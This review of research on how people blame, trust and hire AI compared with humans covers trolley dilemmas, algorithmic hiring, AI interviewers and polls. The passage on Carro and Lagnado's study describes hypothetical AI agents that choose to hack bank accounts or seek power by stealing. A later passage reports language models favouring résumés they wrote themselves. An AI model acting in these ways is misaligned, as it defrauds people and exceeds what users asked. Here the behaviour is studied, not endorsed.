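That expectation goes back to experiments based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to kill one person to save several. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) introduced a version in which four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If nobody intervenes, the train will hit a wall and kill all four. A repairman or a repair robot can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill a single miner.

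Switching the train is the utilitarian choice, the one with the best overall outcome. Someone who holds the deontological view that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the outcome would leave the switch alone.

In two online experiments with a total of 316 participants, people expected robots more strongly than humans to make the sacrifice, and blamed robots more for failing to make it. Participants generally considered the sacrifice permissible for a human, yet they blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that people in both Japan and the United States also blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene.

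Sympathy for humans, rather than hostility to machines, may explain why people blame a robot more harshly than a person for doing nothing. People can imagine how hard it would be to send a train towards someone, so they may excuse a person who cannot do it. They have less reason to excuse a robot that feels no horror.

Studies find differences in how much people blame AI agents and humans more consistently than differences in what people expect of them. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz ran three studies of a national security dilemma and concluded that people apply the same norms to artificial agents and humans but blame them to different degrees.

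Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, also used the mine train dilemma, with a much larger sample of 1,002 American adults, whom they surveyed in August 2025. One group judged the repairman, a second judged the robot, a third judged the robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it, and a fourth judged the engineers for how they programmed it.

| Who participants judged | Switching is permissible | Should switch |
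|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants considered the sacrifice equally permissible for the repairman and the robot. Slightly more people said the robot should make the sacrifice than said the repairman should, as in the 2015 experiments, but the 5.6-point difference could be due to chance. With about 250 people in each group, a true difference of up to about 13 points remains possible. The experiment did not measure blame, so it does not challenge the finding that people blame robots more for doing nothing.

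Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to approve of the sacrifice, even though they could have worked out that somebody had programmed the robot. Chen and Xie suggest that people apply stricter rules once they notice the human choices behind a machine. Programmers also have time to reflect, unlike a repairman at the switch.

The evidence for this is strongest when the robot with engineers is compared with the robot alone. Differences from the repairman were less certain. For example, the share of participants who thought the engineers should program the robot to switch the train was 7.8 percentage points lower than the share who thought the repairman should switch it, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). Still, if people judged humans more kindly as members of their own group, adding humans to the story should not have made their judgments stricter.

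People also care about who a robot saves, not just how many. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants about a robot that can rescue either one innocent accident victim or two people who caused the accident. Participants judged the robot more favourably for saving the innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. Unlike in the mine train dilemma, the robot did not have the option of doing nothing. Chen and Xie also cite research by Kneer and Viehoff in which people were more likely to want scarce resources distributed fairly when an AI made the decision than when a human did, even if another distribution would do more good overall.

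### Blame for crashes and crimes

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the street. The car detected the need to brake a few seconds before the crash but didn't brake, and its backup driver braked too late. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to divide the blame in similar hypothetical cases, where a human and a machine share control of a car.

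When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that had made it. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers warned that the public may therefore underreact to faults in automated cars.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo et al., 2021) proposes that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, people should blame a driver who hits somebody by accident less than a machine that does the same, because the driver can point to her good intentions. They should also blame a person who causes harm on purpose more than a machine that causes the same harm.

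More recent work does not always find that people judge humans and machines differently. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and that this effect was equally strong for humans and autonomous machines. The more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether the other was a human or a machine.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much a user and an AI agent were each to blame for hacking bank accounts. In one story, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user tells the AI only to make money, and the AI decides to hack. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking.

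| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Was asked to make money and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every role. The gap was largest when the human or AI followed orders and smallest when they chose the crime themselves. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy, since a person can refuse an order to commit a crime, while people may see an AI as a tool that does what its user wants.

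The stories differed in more than the label, because an AI that gives orders to a person is much stranger than a person who gives orders to an AI. The researchers also recruited people for the swapped stories separately, and these participants were about seven years older on average. But the age difference is unlikely to explain gaps as large as 20 to 40 points.

Participants seemed to care whether an AI had chosen to commit a crime, but much less whether it had also chosen the goal. In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019) predicted that people would hold robots more responsible as they became more autonomous. Blame for the AI did rise from 47 to 74 when it chose to hack instead of following orders. But it stayed at about 73 in another story, where the AI decided on its own to seek power and stole money to get it.

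When the stories included a developer, participants judged the user less severely than before, but their judgements of the AI hardly changed. In one story, the developer had discovered before release that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated that developer's blame at 78.

People also blamed the user less when the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. A company that describes its product as a chain of separate components may therefore change who people blame without changing what the product does.

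### Outrage at discrimination by an algorithm

Amazon developed a program to screen job applications, then abandoned it after discovering that it marked down those containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based a series of experiments on this case. In their main test, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had given female applicants lower ratings.

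Participants' outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm had discriminated and 73 when the specialist had (*d* = −0.42). They also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice (59 against 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. Seeing less prejudice plausibly made participants less outraged, but this is not proven, because people who are angrier may also attribute worse motives to whoever discriminated.

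The researchers had first tested 240 people and found no significant difference, so they registered a plan to recruit more. Adding participants after an unclear result can produce false findings, but the final result held after a correction for this. Five further experiments on race, age and gender also found less outrage at algorithms, with gaps from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest gap came from the largest sample, 1,503 people in the United Kingdom.

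Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, people were again less outraged at an algorithm than at a human. The gap was larger among those who said they knew more about AI, and those who said they knew little reacted about equally to both. Ignorance of how algorithms work therefore does not explain the gap.

People may still be angry at the company that uses the algorithm. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the company before and after participants learned of the discrimination.

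| Who screened applications | Outrage before | Outrage after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 11 | 60 | 49 |
| Algorithm | 24 | 65 | 41 |

Discrimination by an algorithm increased outrage less than discrimination by a human did, but people were angrier from the start at a company that let an algorithm screen applicants. The final levels of outrage did not reliably differ. The algorithm therefore appears to protect the company only if a study measures the increase in outrage rather than its final level. In a separate experiment, however, people were less likely to hold the company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated than if a human had.

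Bigman and colleagues also tested whether people give algorithms less credit. Participants compared two companies that hired unusually many women, one because of an algorithm and the other because of a human specialist. They rated the company with the algorithm less positively (42 against 51). Praise for both companies was modest, perhaps because some participants thought it was unfair too that the algorithm and the specialist had rated women more highly than men.

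### Leniency or a denial of responsibility

People may blame an AI less because they hold it responsible but forgive it, or because they don't think an AI can be responsible. The results on praise favour the second explanation. Leniency gives people no reason to withhold praise, whereas those who think an algorithm has no motives will give it less blame and less praise.

People still hold AIs responsible to some degree. They gave an AI that chose to rob banks 74 points of blame out of 100, and they paid to punish selfish bots about as often as selfish humans. How much responsibility they assign seems to depend on how freely the AI acted and whether it seems capable of a bad motive.

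Part of this blame may also come from how researchers word their stories and questions. In seven experiments, *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* compared stories that described a robot as if it had mental states with stories that did not. When the stories described mental states, people held the robot more responsible for bad results than for good ones. The pattern reversed when the researchers removed these descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility. Someone who "blames" a machine may mean only that it caused the harm, as people blame the weather for a delay. Nearly all of this research also relies on written stories, and in the pooled experiments these produced a larger gap in responsibility than real encounters did.

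If people disliked AIs as outsiders, we would expect them to blame an AI more than a human, punish it more harshly and praise it less. People do praise an AI less, but in most of these experiments they also blame it less. The clearest exception is the robot that fails to sacrifice one miner to save four. People blame it more than a human who makes the same choice, but sympathy for the human can explain the difference.

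A more flexible in-group view could still fit the evidence. If people expect more of their own group, as they sometimes do in the ultimatum game, they could blame and praise AI agents less because they see them as outsiders. Denying that a machine can be responsible could also be a way of excluding it from the moral community.

But people also blame young children less than adults, which Bigman and Gray attribute to children's limited ability to think and plan. Lighter blame for an AI is therefore poor evidence that people see it as an outsider, because they also blame young children in their own families less.

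## How people treat AI in hiring

Employers use AI to interview and rank applicants, applicants use it to write their applications, and some firms buy AI instead of hiring people. People can react differently to these uses. An applicant may be happy to talk to an AI interviewer but resent a rival who had AI write their cover letter, and object if the firm gives the job to an AI.

### Letting an algorithm choose whom to hire

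In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) recruited 744 Americans to act as workers and 754 to act as managers in an online experiment. The workers spent two minutes each on logic puzzles, counting zeros in grids, and a "job task" that mixed both. The managers then chose whom to hire from each of 20 pairs of workers, knowing only each worker's gender and scores on the first two tasks. A manager earned £2 if the worker she hired in one randomly chosen pair had done better than the other in the job task. A hired worker earned an extra 50 pence.

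An algorithm trained on the results of at least 200 workers was given the same task as the managers. It picked the better worker in 67% of pairs, compared with 56% for the managers. Workers chose whether a manager or the algorithm would decide about them, and managers chose whether to hand their decisions over to the algorithm.

| Who chose, and what they learned first | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
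| Workers, basic description only | 47% |
| Workers, algorithm ignores gender | 59% |
| Workers, algorithm's formula | 51% |
| Managers, basic description only | 34% |
| Managers, number of their own hires that were correct | 50% |
| Managers, algorithm's formula | 32% |

The managers clearly preferred their own judgement, which cost them about 22 pence each on average. The evidence of aversion among workers is much weaker. Dargnies and colleagues call the 53% of workers who chose a manager "algorithm-averse", but with about 250 workers in each condition, that share isn't statistically distinguishable from an even split. Workers also want the judge who is more likely to hire them, and have no particular reason to want the more accurate one.

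Explaining how the algorithm worked made no reliable difference to either group. The formula was

predicted score = 0.33 × puzzles + 0.39 × counting + 2.6, minus 0.35 for men.

The algorithm deducted points from men because women had done better in the job task than men with the same first two scores. A man who solved 5 puzzles and 6 counting exercises would get a predicted score of 6.24, and a woman who solved 4 and 6 would get 6.26, so the algorithm would hire the woman. But the researchers did not find that the formula put men off more than women. They suggest that some participants may have thought it too simple to work well or not understood it.

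Feedback had a much larger effect on managers, even though it was about their own performance, not the algorithm's. Dargnies and colleagues attribute the effect to overconfidence, because it was strongest among managers who had overestimated themselves. But the average manager overestimated only slightly, believing that 11.5 of 20 hires were correct when 11.2 were. The researchers' estimates also imply that feedback raised delegation by about 13 percentage points among managers who had guessed their score exactly. Being sure that they had scored 11 out of 20, barely better than chance, may have been enough to make managers find the algorithm attractive.

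### Letting an AI conduct the interview

The largest experiment on AI in hiring, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), drew on 70,884 applications for 48 job postings at a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. Of these applications, 67,056 were eligible for the experiment, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment. Applicants were randomly assigned to speak to a human recruiter, speak to an AI voice agent, or choose between them. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants also knew that a human recruiter made every hiring decision.

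Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI (69% of walk-in applicants and 82% of remote ones). The AI interviews also led to more hires. Of the applicants assigned to a human, 8.70% received a job offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI, an increase of 12%. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on interview quality, offers and retention. In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired through AI interviews were no less productive.

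Applicants rated the AI interviews as less natural than the human ones but about equally fair, and they were about as willing to recommend the firm to a friend after either kind. But in 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant ended the conversation because they did not want to speak to an AI.

Recruiters gave applicants slightly higher interview scores when the AI had asked the questions (2.01 against 1.90 out of 3), but relied less on those scores when making offers. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 9 percentage points after a human interview and by between 4 and 5 points after an AI one. This difference may not reflect distrust of AI, because recruiters had conducted all the human interviews they reviewed, and most people probably put more faith in a conversation they took part in than in one they read or heard.

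The 78% figure probably also reflects convenience, not just how much applicants like AI. Applicants could talk to the AI at any time, including immediately after the invitation, whereas a human recruiter had to find a free slot. Among survey respondents who had a choice, 65% of those who expected AI to affect them badly at work picked the AI, compared with 77% of those who expected it to help them, so opinions about AI made little difference to the choice.

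Some applicants may also have chosen the interviewer they thought would make them look better. Those who chose the AI scored lower on the firm's language test (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6) and its analytical test. In follow-up research described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used data from the experiment to model what happens if employers notice this pattern. In their model, an employer who treats the choice as information about ability hires more accurately, but weaker applicants are worse off than if their interviewer had been assigned at random.

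### A human decision and an AI interviewer

The most important difference between the two experiments is that the online workers chose who would decide whether to hire them, while the applicants in the Philippines chose only who would interview them. In the Philippines, a human made the hiring decision either way. A person who wants a human to make that decision could therefore choose the manager in the first experiment and the AI in the second without contradicting herself.

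Other evidence suggests that many applicants do care about this distinction. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), job seekers chose between descriptions of hiring processes with varying features. They were 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human decided after receiving an AI's suggestions than if the AI decided alone. Human involvement mattered more to them than a right to appeal, a right to opt out or an audit for bias. The review of AI recruitment also describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation if a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection.

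Job seekers may want a human involved to catch the AI's mistakes, or because they think a person ought to make such decisions. If they are mainly worried about mistakes, a more accurate AI would weaken the preference. When the researchers varied how often the system made errors, participants valued appeals, opt-outs and audits about as much at higher error rates as at lower ones. This suggests that people want these protections for more than correcting mistakes. The researchers could not draw the same conclusion about human involvement.

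The stakes differed too. A worker in the online experiment could gain 50 pence, and choosing the algorithm saved her no time. A job seeker may benefit a lot from an interview today instead of next week. Most of the applicants did not insist on a human, even though a real job was at stake.

Experience with the AI interview probably explains the applicants' fairness ratings better than it explains their choice of interviewer, because those who rated the interview had just been through it, while those who chose an interviewer did so beforehand. Dargnies and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lee in which people considered human hiring decisions fairer than algorithmic ones, and a 2019 study by Kaibel and others in which people found a fictitious company less attractive if an algorithm did the hiring. Neither finding came from people who had applied for a real job. In the pooled experiments, some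 of the largest gaps also came from imagined encounters.

#### Applicants who expect discrimination

Applicants who expect a human interviewer to be prejudiced have a good reason to prefer a machine. In the Philippines, 5.98% of survey respondents who had spoken to a human said the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 3.30% of those who had spoken to the AI. The first figure is only 22 people, so the true difference could be considerably smaller or larger. Applicants may also be slower to see prejudice in a machine that treats them badly. In the experiments by Bigman and colleagues, people attributed less prejudice to an algorithm that discriminated than to a human who did.

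In the online experiment, Dargnies and colleagues asked workers how many men they expected the managers and the algorithm to each hire out of every 100 people. Women were about 8 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm for every ten fewer men they expected it to hire compared with the managers. Men were about 4 points more likely to choose it for every ten more men they expected it to hire. These are correlations, but the researchers also changed the algorithm. When it ignored gender, 59% of workers chose it, compared with 47% otherwise, and the increase did not reliably differ between women and men.

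People therefore seem to prefer an algorithm when they expect it to treat them more fairly, but their expectations can be badly wrong. The average worker thought that managers would favour men slightly and that the algorithm would be nearly neutral. In the researchers' pairs, women made up 56% of the managers' hires and 85% of the algorithm's. Only half of the workers chose the judge more likely to hire them, about the same as if they had chosen at random.

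These findings fit the view that people act on what they expect of an AI. Loyalty to humans as a group is a weaker explanation because it would not lead a woman to choose an AI over a human manager, even if she disliked his views on women.

### Penalties for people who use AI at work

When a worker uses AI as a tool, any social or financial penalty falls on a human. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently paid workers less if they had used AI, both in imagined cases and when paying real gig workers real money. The penalty did not depend on participants thinking the work was worse. They believed that workers who used AI had put in less effort, contributed less to the result and deserved less credit. The penalty shrank when an employment contract made it harder to cut pay.

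Clients may pay less for work done with AI without disliking AI, because many people think that pay should reflect effort as well as results. Similarly, the judges who paid to cut the bonuses of language model users may not have disliked AI. Paying less for the same text or design may still look unfair, since the client receives the same value.

Workers expect to be judged for relying on AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment in which 450 American online workers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would help determine who got a contract extension. Workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and their accuracy fell as a result. The researcher later asked workers whether their feedback should mention their reliance on AI, and about 30% wanted to leave it out.

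Workers held back even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge their likely accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. Their caution suggests they feared a worse evaluation, but it does not show that evaluators would have marked them down. An evaluator who uses AI every day might judge other users more kindly than one who never does. A low rating could also be sensible if workers who follow an AI closely miss more of its mistakes.

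The first reader of a job applicant's résumé may also be an AI. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* reports that language models consistently preferred résumés they had generated to those written by humans or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. An AI-written résumé might therefore help an applicant get past an AI screener but count against her if a human reader recognises that AI wrote it.

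### The price of preferring a human worker

Saying that humans should get the work costs an employer nothing, but hiring them may. Suppose that an AI does a job for 10 and a human does it equally well for 11. An employer who hires the human gives up 1, so she shows a premium for human work of at least

(11 − 10) / 10 = 10%.

If she would still hire the human at 11.50 but not at 12, her premium is between 15% and 20%.

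This works only if the human and the AI do equally good work, because otherwise part of the extra payment is for quality. Chen, Shan and Yang's registered experiment would measure the premium this way. When quality differs, researchers can instead not tell some buyers who did the work, and see how much those buyers pay for quality alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, did this with computer games in three studies with 1,025 Americans. Human participants designed simple games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. Other games were both designed and coded by AI. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play one of these games instead of the plain version it was based on. A randomly drawn price determined whether they bought it, so they had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them.

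In the first study, buyers would pay 47 cents on average for a game the AI designed and 37 cents for one a human designed. The table shows the AI's advantage across the studies.

| What buyers knew | Extra amount they would pay for the AI's games |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who designed each game | 6.8 cents |
| Whether a human or an AI designed it | 6.0 cents |

If buyers had valued human work for its own sake, the AI's advantage should have shrunk when they knew who had designed each game. It shrank by 0.8 cents, about 2% of the price of a human-designed game, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.79).

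Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that people prefer human-made products. But the difference of 0.8 cents (*p* = 0.79) has a margin of error of about 6 cents, so the true premium for human-made products could be as high as 6 or 7 cents, or roughly 18%. The experiment could easily have missed a premium of 10%. Its result also doesn't clearly contradict Zhang and Gosline, whose raters said they would pay about 20% more for advertising texts by a human expert.

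The participants were also customers buying a minute of entertainment, whereas an employer may feel more responsible for a person she hires or turns away. Because the human designers also used AI, the experiment compared a human working with an AI to an AI working alone.

The designers had expected to beat the AI. Before they saw its ideas, amateurs predicted that buyers would pay 9 cents more for their own games than for the AI's, and professionals from creative industries predicted 17 cents more. The recruiters in the Philippines also underestimated the AI that did part of their job. People who prefer a human worker may therefore simply be underestimating the AI, in which case the premium would fall once they saw what it could do.

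#### Concern for jobs

Employers may also pay a premium for human workers out of concern for their income rather than group loyalty. If so, they would presumably pay a smaller premium for a person who already had a secure salary. If the premium fell from 10% to 4% for such a person, for example, concern for income would explain 6 of the 10 points, and the other 4 would need a different explanation.

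In a similar comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers that the designer of a human-made game would receive the amount they offered, and told others that their offer would not affect the designer's pay. The first group offered no more than the second, so concern for the designers' income had no detectable effect. However, the amounts were tiny and nobody's livelihood was at stake.

People also care whether workers enjoy what they do. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), participants assigned tasks to either a human or an AI worker. The researchers modelled the probability of choosing the human as

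σ(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × (human's accuracy − AI's accuracy) + *b*₂ × human's enjoyment),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The ratio of *b*₂ to *b*₁ shows how much accuracy people will give up for the worker's enjoyment. About 35 points of enjoyment made up for a 10-point disadvantage in accuracy, so each point of enjoyment was worth a little under 0.3 points of accuracy. A general preference for humans would appear in *b*₀, which does not depend on how the worker feels about the task. An experiment that recorded only how often people chose the human would mix the two motives together.

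Firms also have practical reasons to hire people. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes an experiment in which managers at 1,435 German firms said how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Managers were more willing to use AI for standardised tasks than for complex ones, and those who used AI more themselves were more willing in general. The researchers warn that firms that stop hiring juniors may run short of the experienced staff they need to check an AI's output. An employer who pays 11 for a junior when an AI could do the same work for 10 may therefore be paying extra to train a future expert.

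People still object to automating some jobs when they imagine an AI that is better and cheaper than humans. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 people about 940 occupations. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, Americans accepted automation in about 30% of occupations with today's AI and in 58% if a more advanced AI outperformed humans at lower cost. Doubts about ability or price can't explain their objection to automating the other 42%, but concern about unemployment, moral principle or loyalty to humans might.

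An older study by researchers at the Technical University of Munich gives a reason to doubt that loyalty is the main motive. CMM's *Bracing for an Artificial Intelligence Takeover* (2019) reports that they surveyed more than 2,000 workers in Europe and North America. Most preferred that other people who lose their jobs be replaced by humans rather than robots, but they said they would find it less upsetting to lose their own job to a robot than to a human. If they simply wanted humans to have the work, they should have preferred a human replacement in both cases.

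## What polls show and what they cannot show

Pollsters mostly ask about AI on its own, for example whether it worries people or whether it should decide who gets a loan. Without a matching question about a human, the answers can't show a bias against AI. Polls do have one advantage over most of the experiments, which is that pollsters try to question a cross-section of a whole country, not just people who sign up for paid studies.

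### Worry about AI in general

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. The latest wave (Pew Research Center, 2026) included 3,488 US adults, ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Equally concerned and excited |
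|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Nearly all the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Concern has barely changed since, even though many more people now use AI. The share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 44% in February 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

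Other polls show a recent rise in pessimism. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% in 2023. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,397 US adults by phone from 19 to 23 March 2026 and found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025.

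The difference between Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 55% probably comes mostly from the questions. Gallup asked about society and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did. Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives and reported no such middle answer. Changes in the answers to one question over time are therefore more informative than the result of any single poll.

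#### Age and experience

Young Americans use AI the most and expect the most harm from it. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and asked what impact AI would have over the next 20 years.

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect a negative impact on society | Expect a negative impact on themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 37% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 30% |
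| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 28% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 28% |

Part of the age gap exists because more older people are unsure. When asked how AI would affect society, 21% of the oldest group and 8% of the youngest said they did not know. Among those who gave a view, 44% of the oldest and 52% of the youngest expected a negative impact, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. About 15% of each group expected a positive impact.

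The gap also seems to be new. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports a similar trend.

This does not mean that using AI makes people worry, because young adults differ from older ones in other ways, including how much of their working life lies ahead. A more direct comparison comes from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which surveyed 5,154 US adults online from 5 July to 1 August 2026. It found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults.

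Worry also differs from distrust. Someone may fear losing her job to AI because she finds it accurate. In the Quinnipiac poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned than those who said they knew hardly anything (50% versus 31%), but less likely to think they could hardly ever trust information from AI (25% versus 44%).

#### Comparing countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest international study. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems (The New Times, Rwanda).

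This figure is not directly comparable with a YouGov (2026) poll from 13 to 16 February 2026, in which 58% of Americans said they trusted AI not much or not at all. Being willing to trust a system is different from trusting it a lot, and the surveys were more than a year apart. Only a survey that asks the same question in several countries at about the same time can show whether one public trusts AI less than another.

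### Why worry is not in-group bias

A translator who fears that AI will take her work might be just as afraid of a cheap agency that employs human translators. She would worry about her income even if she felt no loyalty to humans as a group.

Many of the worries in polls are of this kind. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure. Most also expressed distrust of humans, since 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively.

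Answers also vary with politics. In the Rutgers polls, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The overall figure stayed at about 46%. These answers probably reflect views about who controls AI, because a stable preference for humans over machines would not explain why the parties swapped positions in less than two years.

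People also have different things in mind when they answer. When Gottfried and colleagues asked what type of AI people thought of first, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Someone picturing the Terminator and someone picturing a search engine may both say they are concerned, but we can't infer from this how either would treat a chatbot in a trust game.

None of this rules out in-group bias. Some people may worry more about AI because it is not human, but a question about worry can't separate that motive from the others.

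### Letting an AI decide or manage

People object more to AI when it has power over them. The Rutgers researchers asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and who has a medical procedure first. Fewer than 10% of people would let an AI make any of these decisions unsupervised, and about half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wanted no AI involved at all. Others would let it help but not decide, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Rutgers' earlier *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey* found that 7% to 9% would let AI make such decisions.

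These answers are good evidence that Americans want humans to supervise AI. They are weaker evidence that people prefer a human decision-maker to an equally good AI, because respondents did not compare the two. Many people might also object to a single official deciding parole without supervision.

Quinnipiac came closer to a fair comparison by asking people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even so, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a sign of distrust in AI.

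Someone with no bias against AI could reasonably want both a human and an AI reader. In the question, the AI was more accurate than a human but not necessarily more accurate than the two together, and a second reader may catch mistakes that the first one misses. The 14% who wanted only a human are more likely to be biased, since they turned down a more accurate reader even as a helper, though some of them may not have believed that the AI was more accurate.

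Gallup asked Americans whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. They still rate AI as worse on every task that Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, but the share who think so fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as people, not better. Opinions about hiring recommendations hardly changed. These questions measure beliefs about ability, so the trend supports the view that people adjust their expectations as AI improves, at least for some tasks.

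#### An AI as a manager

In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% of Americans said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% said they would be willing. Younger people were no more willing, with 82% of Generation Z (those born from 1997 to 2008) saying they would be unwilling, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

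A majority this large probably would not give the same answer about an ordinary human supervisor, since most employees have one. But besides assigning tasks, a supervisor can listen to an excuse, defend her team or recommend someone for promotion, and people may doubt that a program would do any of this. A fairer question would describe a human and an AI supervisor who follow the same rules and have the same powers.

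### Asking the same question about a human and an AI

In the same poll, 51% of Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36% supported it. Some opponents may dislike military strikes no matter who selects the targets. A pollster could test this by asking a random half of the sample about AI and the other half the same question about human officers. If 45% opposed human officers selecting targets, the word "AI" would account for only 6 of the 51 points.

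In a split-sample question, pollsters randomly give each respondent one of two versions. This works like the label-only comparisons in the experiments. Because the assignment is random, the two halves should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from random differences. Each person answers only one version because people who answered both might try to look consistent, or might guess the question's purpose and exaggerate the difference.

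Suppose that 1,000 people are asked about a human loan officer and 55% trust him, while 48% of another 1,000 trust an AI that does the same job. The gap is 7 points. Its margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52/1,000) ≈ 0.044,

or about 4.4 points. The true gap therefore probably lies between 2.6 and 11.4 points, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

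Real polls are less precise than this, because pollsters give some answers more weight to make the sample resemble the population. Quinnipiac's poll of 1,397 people has a margin of error of 3.3 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.6. If the margin in the example grew in the same proportion, it would be about 5.5 points, and the true gap could be as small as 1.5. Detecting small gaps requires very large samples. Even without weighting, reducing the margin to 2 points would take nearly 4,800 people in each half.

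A clear gap would still not prove bias, since people might believe the AI makes more mistakes. The pollster could address this by telling respondents that the human and the AI have the same record, such as 90 correct decisions out of 100.

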